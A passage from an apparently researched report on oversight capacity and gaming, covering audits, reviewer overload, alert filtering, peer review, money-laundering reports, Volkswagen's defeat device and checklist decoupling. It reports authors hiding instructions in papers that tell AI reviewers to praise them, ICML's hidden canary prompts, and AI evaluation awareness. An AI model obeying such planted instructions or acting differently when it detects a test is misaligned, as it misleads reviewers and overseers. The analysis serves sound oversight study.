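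The headline results depend on what one counts, and they don't measure how serious the failures were. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms received a negative opinion in the second round, in 2025, and only one received a fully positive opinion. In KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026), 6% of opinions were negative, down from 11% the year before. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, appears to count opinions on individual duties, while one failed duty can make the opinion on a whole platform negative.

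Auditors have been most cautious about platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks such as threats to elections or to children. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG also advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion on four platforms' risk duties. The concern is genuine, but an auditor could limit its opinion to the evidence it saw and state what that evidence was. Withholding the opinion removes the independent check in cases where the regulator already suspects a problem.

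X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give opinions on those duties, and some were negative. For example, X had told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but it did not produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. A platform that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a critical one, although changing auditors is lawful and can protect independence. The Gujarat experiment removed this weakness by assigning auditors at random.

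The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for refusing even to assess whether it could release X's first risk report, from 2023, to the public, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*. In December 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on how the whole act is working, and it aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027.

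### Following up findings

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives a critical audit has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report". In it, the platform must explain how it will act on each recommendation, or why it won't follow one and what it will do instead. Google notes in its implementation report that the auditor's recommendations should include a timeframe where applicable. The next yearly audit examines the same duties again. The procedure is sensible, but it lets a platform repeat a refusal, and then only the regulator can force a change. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, and that the company again declined to introduce site-wide age checks.

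Companies also fail to act on their own checks. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had often not acted on the results of its product spot checks (law firm Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu can still contest this finding. The law firm also reports that Temu penalised individual shops rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one shop could keep selling through others.

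A report is more likely to lead to repairs if every finding has an owner, a deadline and a re-test, and if somebody keeps a record of what is still open. Such a record for an invented platform might look like this:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Re-test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and database differ by 30% on closed accounts | Head of data engineering | 31 March | Auditor recounts a month of closures from the server logs | Open: counts still differ by 8% |
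| Moderators apply the fraud rule inconsistently | Head of moderation | 30 April | Auditor gives moderators 60 new cases | Closed on 12 May |
| No risk assessment before the launch of a new video feed | Head of product | 31 January | Auditor examines the next launch | Overdue: now with the board |

The owner should be a person with the authority and budget to fix the problem. A compliance officer can send reminders about the mismatched counts but cannot rewrite the software that produces them. The deadline should depend on how much harm the fault could do in the meantime. If a repair will take a year, the owner should also say what will protect people until then, such as a manual check.

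The owner should not decide alone that a finding is closed. The auditor has to test whether conduct has changed, because a new written policy does not show that it has. The test needs new cases, because the 20 decisions that the auditor criticised can be corrected without any change in how later ones are made. The auditor should draw these cases at random and can use the sampling formula to decide how many.

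The record of open findings should give the age of each one, every extension and the name of whoever accepted the risk. A closure rate alone can hide the worst problems. An organisation that has closed 36 of 40 findings can report 90%, even if the other four are the most dangerous and have been open for two years. Listing findings does not ensure that they are fixed, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed, so the record also needs a rule for what happens when a deadline passes, such as automatic referral to the board and then to the regulator.

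Publishing the list of audit findings would let outsiders see which problems return every year, though until a problem is fixed, the organisation may need to withhold details that would help an attacker. Any new auditor should also receive the list and report on each open item, including those the organisation rejected.

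## Matching the volume of work to the reviewers available

Every kind of check, including following up findings, takes the time of people who understand the work. Reviewer capacity is the amount of material that qualified people can examine properly in a given time. If more than that keeps arriving, a queue builds up, and managers usually ask reviewers to spend less time on each item.

### Queues and time per item

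Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports a day and has ten reviewers who can each examine nine. The backlog grows by ten reports a day. After a working year of 250 days it reaches 2,500, and a new report waits almost 28 days to be reviewed. The wait keeps growing for as long as arrivals exceed capacity. An eleventh reviewer would raise capacity to 99 reports a day, which would only slow the growth. A twelfth would raise it to 108, but the team would need more than a year to clear the backlog.

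Capacity that just matches the average isn't enough either, because reports arrive unevenly and nobody can save a quiet hour on Tuesday for the rush on Thursday. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer can examine *m* reports a day on average, *a* reports a day arrive, and both arrivals and examination times vary at random. The average time from arrival to completion, in days, is

1 / (m − a)

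If a reviewer can examine ten reports a day, waiting and review together take an average of half a day per report when eight arrive daily, a full day when nine arrive and ten days when 9.9 arrive. An office that keeps its reviewers busy 99% of the time will therefore be slow, even though it can keep up on average.

Reviewers can find more violations by spending less time on each report, but halving the time helps only if the detection rate falls by less than half. Suppose a reviewer who spends an hour on each report examines eight a day and finds 60% of the violations in them. If one report in ten contains a violation, the reviewer finds an average of 0.48 violations a day. At half an hour each, the reviewer examines 16 reports and finds 0.64 violations a day if the detection rate drops to 40%, but only 0.32 if it drops to 20%.

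Managers can see a backlog, but they can't tell that the detection rate has fallen unless somebody plants known violations and counts how many the reviewers catch. An office under pressure can clear its queue, report that it examined every case and still miss more violations than before.

### When nearly all alerts are false

Automated monitoring can produce work much faster than inspections do. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. It detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted actions:

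real alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alerts that are real = 95 / 10,094 = 0.94%

If one action in 10,000 is a violation, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for every violation. Twenty reviewers who can each examine 40 alerts a day would need more than 12 days to review the alerts from a million actions.

A second filter can sort the alerts before anyone reads them. The table assumes that this filter keeps 80% of the real alerts. It lets through 5% of the false alarms in the middle column and half of them in the last column, because there it tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor.

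| | Monitor alone | Second filter with different weaknesses | Second filter with similar weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.94% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Working days for 20 reviewers | 12.6 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Violations missed | 5 | 24 | 24 |

The filter in the middle column saves nearly 12 days of work but misses 19 more violations. Whether it is worth using depends on how many alerts the reviewers could examine without it. If a million actions arrive every five-day week, 20 reviewers can examine only 4,000 of the 10,094 alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would find about 38 violations, half as many as with the filter.

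The filter's misses are hard to measure, because the 19 violations are scattered among about 9,500 discarded alerts. Reviewers would have to read about 1,400 of those alerts to have a 95% chance of finding even one violation. Planting known violations and counting how many reach a reviewer takes much less work.

In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, screened submissions in several stages for references to papers that do not exist, a common fault in AI-written text. A program looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web, but it raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English (ICLR, 2026). Area chairs and then programme chairs checked the flagged references. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors whose papers were rejected could appeal.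 These safeguards protected honest authors but took up the time of senior researchers who were already overloaded.

### Submissions to machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning conferences have grown faster than their supply of experienced reviewers. The figures below come from the conferences and from two papers written with their organisers, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The NeurIPS figures are from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

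| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% in one year |
| AAAI | About 15,000 (2025) | Over 30,000 (2026) | About 100% in one year |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 277% in three years |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% in five years |

ICLR nearly doubled its area chairs between 2025 and 2026, from 823 to 1,634, but its reviewers increased by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to its 2026 fact sheet. The average number of reviews per recruited reviewer rose from about 2.4 to 3.5. AAAI recruited a committee of more than 28,000, nearly three times as large as the year before. A field can't train experts that quickly, so a committee that nearly triples in a year must include many people with little reviewing experience.

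The next ICLR may be far larger. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, wrote on social media that the 2027 conference had received 60,000 submissions, and attached a screenshot of another researcher's post saying that this was more than in all previous years combined. The figure is unofficial, and some papers may fail the first format checks. If it is roughly right, giving every paper four reviews at the 2026 workload would take about 68,000 reviewers.

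Much of the growth in submissions began before AI could write a passable paper, but AI has since made writing one much less work. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting results, said they would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, under their AI policy. They asked for proof that people had done a substantial part of the work on another 123 (NeurIPS).

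arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, is under the same pressure. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024, 26,646 in September 2025 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate them. That is roughly 135 to 270 papers per volunteer in September 2026.

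Research funders also have more to review. Applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose 60% in a year to 7,710, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. AI may not be the main reason, since the council also made more researchers eligible to apply.

### Reviewers who let AI do the work

Some reviewers cope with the load by having AI write the review. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated and that more than half showed signs of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the estimate has not been peer reviewed. But in a similar test of reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were widely available, the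 software classed nearly all of them as fully human-written, so it seems to rarely flag reviews written without AI.

Reviews that mix human and AI writing are harder to classify. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that many reviewers probably form their own judgement and use AI to polish the wording. A detector that must label each review "human-written" or "AI-generated" cannot distinguish their reviews from those of reviewers who never read the paper.

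ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, tried two policies on reviewers' use of AI in 2026. One banned it entirely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use reported using it in a way the rules prohibited. Common reasons were workload, time pressure and uncertainty about the rules.

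ICML caught far fewer. In the papers it sent to reviewers who were barred from using AI, it hid instructions telling any AI model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its answer. Organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, searched the reviews for them, and checked each match by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false match among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. But they flagged only 1.5% of the reviews, because the method could not detect reviewers who gave the AI only their own notes or removed the hidden text. ICML accepted many missed violations to avoid false accusations. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules.

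Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers, for their own benefit. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers with text addressed to AI reviewers. Most of the instructions were to give a positive review, a few were to recommend acceptance, and three papers included an outline of the review to write. A reviewer who reads the paper without AI may never notice the text. It works only on AI models, so the trick becomes more worthwhile as more reviewers use them.

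### Banks that report too much

Authors create the excess material in scholarly review, but in the fight against money laundering the overseer may create it by punishing failures to report. Banks must tell the authorities about transactions they find suspicious. The American authority, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that only about 10% of the reports in Europe led to further investigation. The rest may still have been useful, since a name in an old report may matter when the same person turns up in a later case.

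*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents the first formal model of excessive reporting. Banks face fines if they fail to report money laundering, and if the fines are too high, they also report transactions that are only slightly suspicious. The authorities use the reports to choose whom to investigate, so more reports can leave them with less information.

A simplified version shows why. Let *s* be the probability that a transaction is money laundering, *F* the fine the bank can expect if it stays silent about a transaction that is, and *k* the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

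s · F > k

If filing a report costs a bank $50 and the expected fine for failing to report money laundering is $5,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being money laundering. If the expected fine rises to $50,000, it reports anything above 0.1%. Reporting every transaction would help investigators no more than reporting none. The bank pays to file the reports and the authorities pay to read them, so the bank has no reason to consider how many they can read.

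Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* that lawmakers in Europe and the United States tried to reduce over-reporting by replacing fixed reporting rules with a "risk-based" approach. Unger and van Waarden (2009) found in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* that the number of reports still rose in most countries while their quality fell, because banks still feared penalties for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception, with fewer and better reports. Unger and van Waarden attribute this partly to a more cooperative legal culture, which another country could not easily copy.

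Pressure on banks can produce useful reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This need not contradict Takáts. Pressure may lead a careless bank to notice real money laundering, while a bank that already reports every doubtful payment can only add weaker cases. An overseer can distinguish the two by tracking what share of each bank's reports proves useful as the number grows.

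### What the remedies cost

An overseer can reduce what arrives, spend less effort on each item or increase capacity. Each remedy brings a new kind of error.

| Remedy | How it reduces the load | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limits | Fewer items arrive | Good work is shut out, or authors find a way around the limit |
| Smaller scope | Each item takes less time | Nobody checks what falls outside the scope |
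| Paid reviewers | More people agree to review | Some review for the money and lack the expertise |
| Triage by risk | The most worrying items get most of the time | Violations with low risk scores go unread |
| Automated first reading | A program does part of the work | The program repeats one mistake across thousands of items |

For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, and to one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR says about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author. It rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted them at about half the rate of papers whose authors served on the committee, though many were excellent. The 20-paper limit will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. If the unofficial count for 2027 is right, submissions roughly tripled despite both limits, though they might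 have risen more without them. ICLR acknowledges that qualified reviewers may now lend their names to papers they did not work on.

ArXiv now limits each person to two papers a month, with no more than three waiting at any time. According to Xataka, moderation will still be slow, and some researchers wonder whether it is worth waiting months for a paper to appear.

Reducing the scope of review saves less work than it might seem. ICML tells reviewers that they need not read the appendices, but these often contain the proofs and experimental details. A conference could also judge only whether a paper is correct and leave its importance to readers, but ICLR points out that correctness, though more objective, can take a huge amount of work to check. Hiemstra would have conferences invite their speakers. That would remove most of the reviewing but give the organisers much more power over whose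 work people hear.

Payment seems to help a little, though it can't quickly increase the number of qualified reviewers. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested an offer of $250 per review. About 53% of researchers offered payment agreed to review, compared with 48% of those asked to work unpaid. The paid reviews arrived about a day sooner, with no clear difference in quality. At that rate, ICLR's 76,139 reviews in 2026 would have cost $19 million, or nearly $1,000 per submission.

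Triage makes better use of the reviewers a conference already has. AAAI gave every paper at least two human reviews in a first phase and sought more only for the papers that passed. This saves work on weak papers, but a good paper may be rejected because it drew two unsympathetic reviewers. The NeurIPS duplicate experiments showed that reviewers disagree often enough for this to matter. A conference could measure the loss by sending a random sample of the papers rejected in the first phase through the second. A bank regulator could likewise check a random sample of the reports that its software ranks as harmless.

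### Trials of AI as a first reader

In the first large trial of AI in conference reviewing, the AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial at ICLR 2025, where about half of 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback. A system of five AI models looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks, then privately sent suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

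Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. But reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of only 14 words more than the others, and the trial did not test whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. Since reviewers had to read the suggestions as well as the paper, the system may improve reviews without adding any reviewing capacity. The system used a model from mid-2024, so a newer one might give better suggestions.

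ICML's two policies made a larger test possible in 2026. Kim and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted limited AI use and randomly moved a tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Because many reviewers broke the rules, the trial is a better measure of the policies' effect than of the effect of AI use. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time and 12.5% said it made the work take longer. If those reports are accurate, allowing limited AI use could ease the workload without changing which papers get in.

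AAAI used an AI system to write one full, clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including the ability to spot technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor faults. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

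AAAI did not replace any human reviewers, and its results support using AI as an additional reader more than as a substitute. Different human reviewers miss different things, but a single AI system may have the same blind spot in all 22,977 papers. It may also entrench one view of good research. In *The Machine Starts*, a critical essay on a paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington that claims AI outperforms human reviewers, Musgrave worries that prompts could lock in whatever standards prevailed when they were written.

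A better test would count the errors reviewers find with and without AI. Biswas and colleagues inserted faults into published papers and found that their system detected more of them than a simple AI prompt did, but this does not show how the system compares with people. Human reviewers may also detect few errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. In 2026, NeurIPS began a randomised experiment comparing unassisted reviewing with two kinds of AI help. If the organisers also planted errors in some of the papers, they could learn whether reviewers with an AI assistant read more carefully or just finish sooner.

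## Detecting and reducing gaming

Gaming means improving a measured result without improving the conduct it is meant to measure. Adding reviewers does not prevent gaming, because they may all be examining the same manipulated figures.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote in the 1970s that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it monitors. One of his examples was police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers inflated the figure by recording a complaint only after solving the case. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed, which distorted the work of the courts.

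The economist Charles Goodhart had made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart (2006) words it as a statistical regularity that "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may be genuine but depend on the institutions of the time. For example, a central bank may notice that spending rises and falls with bank deposits. If it then restricts deposits, lenders and borrowers find other routes, and spending no longer follows deposits. This can happen without anyone cheating. The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

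Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and neither he nor Goodhart said how quickly a measure becomes unreliable. An overseer can't predict when a reward will do harm without knowing what else the party being overseen could do with its time.

### Rewarding one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, writing and speech. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

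A safety inspector who works ten hours a day might split her time between visiting factories, which her employer counts, and making sure that factories repair the faults she found earlier, which nobody counts. Visits find the faults but achieve nothing unless the faults are repaired, so the value of her day can be modelled as the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other.

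| Hours visiting | Hours following up | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An employee on a fixed salary is willing to divide her ten-hour day between visits and a second task as her employer asks, and five hours on each is best. If she finds both tasks equally tiring, even a tiny bonus for each visit makes it best for her to spend all ten hours on visits. The number of visits doubles but the value of her work falls to zero, so the employer does best to offer no bonus.

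The result is less extreme if the bonus also makes her work longer. Let *v* be the value of one more hour of visits, *u* the value of one more hour of follow-up, and *s* the hours of follow-up lost for each hour of visits gained. For a worker who does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per hour of visits becomes

reward = v − s · u

Suppose an hour of visits is worth $40 and takes half an hour away from follow-up. If follow-up is worth $60 an hour, the best bonus is $10 per hour of visits, which is the $40 gained minus the $30 of follow-up lost. If follow-up is worth $80 an hour, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than that, the employer should discourage visits, perhaps with a cap. But if visiting makes follow-up easier, a strong bonus makes sense.

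The case for a fixed salary assumes that people do some work without extra pay. An inspector who did only what earned her a bonus would neglect follow-up however high her salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. An inspectorate could pay one team by the visit and a second team a salary to follow up on repairs, although the first team might then hurry its visits.

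Penalties divert effort in the same way as rewards. A coke plant fined only for smoke from its stack has a reason to move its engineers from fixing leaking pipes to reducing that smoke.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

An organisation that knows when it will be measured can behave well at that moment. The EPA publishes a yearly calendar of the days its part-time air monitors will run. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of American particle monitors ran only one day in six.

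*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to estimate daily particle pollution around 1,193 air monitoring sites, in 563 US counties, that take readings only one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days, about the same as the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap was over 7% after a month in which a county's average had exceeded the yearly standard. There was no gap when recent readings had been far below the standard.

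A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so traffic and factory shifts cannot explain the pattern. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 part-time monitors for pollutants without a legal standard. When the EPA retired a part-time monitor, the gap at that site closed because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back briefly for the monitor and had not moved the pollution to other days.

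The satellite could not show who was responsible. Factories rarely know last month's official readings, but local governments do, and they face consequences when their county fails the standard. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to begin an air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to explain the whole gap.

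Local governments that run air-quality monitors can also turn them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, 2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the local government had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A missing reading is therefore worth investigating, particularly when whoever runs the monitor had reason to expect a bad one.

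### Cars that recognised the test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They concluded that it could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in a car that enough people would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they instead wrote software to recognise the official test.

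In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. The software looked for this sequence and other clues. These included steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the car used its full emission controls. On the road it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

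The regulators' routine checks of cars already in use had found nothing. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes.

Researchers exposed the software by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. It hired West Virginia University, whose engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on Californian roads. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, depending on the route. The third stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. The first two cars then passed the official test in a Californian laboratory, emitting about half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU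 study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens.

On the road, the dirtiest car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times what it had emitted in the laboratory. Some difference is normal, since real roads have hills and impatient drivers. Carder, one of the researchers, says in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a gap of three to four times would not have surprised the team. The much larger gap was a reason to investigate, but it did not prove cheating, because a faulty part could also have caused it.

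Volkswagen used that doubt for more than 18 months, while its employees gave regulators test results and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. Meanwhile, the company improved the software to also check the steering wheel's angle, and told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. The regulators made more progress by asking more specific questions and testing the cars themselves. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, makes testing AI difficult in a similar way.

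### Compliance on paper

When nobody can measure conduct directly, an organisation can satisfy an auditor with documents. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made this the central theme of *The Audit Society* (1997), which argued that Britain had greatly expanded auditing with little evidence that it worked. Auditors cannot easily judge teaching or medical care, so they examine the organisation's system for checking itself. The organisation then builds a system that is easy to audit. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", which reassure the people who rely on them whether or not the work has improved.

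The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies to look legitimate but keep them separate from daily work, a practice they called decoupling. Westphal and Zajac (2001) found decoupling among American companies that announced share buybacks and then did not carry them out. It was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

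Levy and colleagues (2012) compared surgical checklist records with direct observation of 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston. Before the first cut, the checklist asks the team to confirm such things as the patient's identity. The records showed that teams had completed this part of the checklist in every operation, but the observers saw no team carry out all 13 items, and the average was four.

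Ticking boxes without doing the checks may also explain why such checklists have had uneven results. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a checklist. After Ontario made one compulsory, its hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Ontario's death rate was already low, and the earlier study had no comparison group. The Houston observations are better evidence of decoupling because they compare the form with what the team did.

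Staff may also faithfully follow a policy that doesn't work. Bromley and Powell (2012) treat this as a separate kind of decoupling, between means and ends. An observer in the operating theatre would see every step completed, so the only sign of the problem would be that patients did no better.

### Signs of gaming

Each kind of manipulation tends to leave a different pattern in the data, and most of the patterns also have innocent explanations.

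| What somebody manipulates | Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timing of conduct | Better results on days known in advance | Measure on the other days too | A weekly or seasonal pattern |
| Conduct during a test | A pass in the test and a failure in normal use | Measure in normal use | Harsher conditions outside the laboratory |
| The paperwork | Complete forms but no change in practice or results | Watch the work | The observer missed a step |
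| The reading, as some Gujarat auditors did | Results bunched just inside the limit | Repeat the measurement | Organisations aim just inside the limit |
| The choice of cases, as some surgeons did | Easier cases than before | Follow everyone who was eligible | Difficult cases went to specialists |

Bunching is the easiest sign to look for, because the overseer already has the data. Suppose the limit is 150, and a regulator has 90 readings between 145 and 150 but only 30 between 150 and 155. If the limit had no effect on the readings, these two narrow bands should contain about 60 each. If the readings are independent, chance would produce such an uneven split less than one time in a million.

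But an honest plant's readings may also bunch just inside the limit, because it may buy only enough filters to meet it. Inspectors can distinguish honest readings from invented ones by measuring again without warning. The honest plant will usually still be just inside the limit, while a plant that invented its readings will often be well above it.

An overseer comparing announced with unannounced checks should choose at random which sites get a warning, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. Suppose inspectors find a blocked fire exit at 10 of 100 sites that had a warning and at 30 of 100 that did not. Managers then clear about two thirds of the blocked exits when they know an inspector is coming. Announced checks alone would have made blocked exits look a third as common as they are.

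A disagreement between two independent measures is most informative when the overseen party can influence only one of them. Satellites were useful for checking air monitors in China and the United States because mayors could not tamper with them. But satellites are less precise than ground instruments, and the one Zou used passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m.

### Countermeasures and how they fail

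Unannounced inspections stop an organisation from preparing, but staff can still change how they work once the inspector arrives. The main body that accredits American hospitals inspects them without warning over several days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the three weeks before and after. Staff evidently took more care, or at least worked differently, while inspectors were present. An overseer who wants to know how an organisation performs in ordinary weeks also needs records from those weeks.

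Frequent checks can deter gaming even when they are predictable, but they cost more. Around monitors that ran one day in three, Zou found a pollution gap of less than 0.3% between monitored and unmonitored days, too small to distinguish from zero. Sites far from any daily monitor still showed signs of gaming. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Switching all of the roughly 600 one-in-six sites to daily monitoring would have added about $12 million a year. Monitoring on random days would avoid most of that cost, but the EPA chose a fixed calendar because random days were harder to administer.

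Varying a test makes it harder to prepare for. Campbell described an American school experiment in which companies were paid when pupils' test scores rose, and taught the pupils the answers to questions in the final test. New questions would have prevented this, but the companies could still have drilled similar questions and neglected everything else. Similarly, varying the speeds in an emissions test doesn't stop a car's software from detecting that the car is on rollers, because the steering wheel doesn't move. Varying a test also makes results harder to compare, since one group may get an easier version.

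Measurement in normal use removes those clues. Under its settlement, Volkswagen had to test its own cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it. The European Union was already preparing road tests for new models when ICCT (2014) published measurements of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. Regulators who use road tests must decide how far results may exceed the laboratory limit. When the European road test took effect in 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times that limit for nitrogen oxides. If the allowance is too small, good cars may fail on a steep road, but manufacturers can design cars to use up a large allowance.

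Using several measures at once helps if no single trick improves them all. Soviet factories with targets set by weight made the heaviest products they could, such as large nails, and those with targets set by number made small ones. Setting both targets would have ruled out the extremes, but factories still would not have known from the targets which nails builders needed. In the two-task example, an employer who also counted completed repairs could safely pay for visits. But if an overseer adds ten measures into one score, the overseen party will work on whichever is easiest to raise.

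Back-checks catch a checker who reports false readings, but not an organisation that behaves differently during every test, because the second checker sees the same altered behaviour. A second laboratory repeating the emissions test would also have passed Volkswagen's cars. A back-check should therefore sometimes use a different method, such as weighing a plant's chemical deliveries when the audit sampled its waste water.

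### What secrecy costs honest organisations

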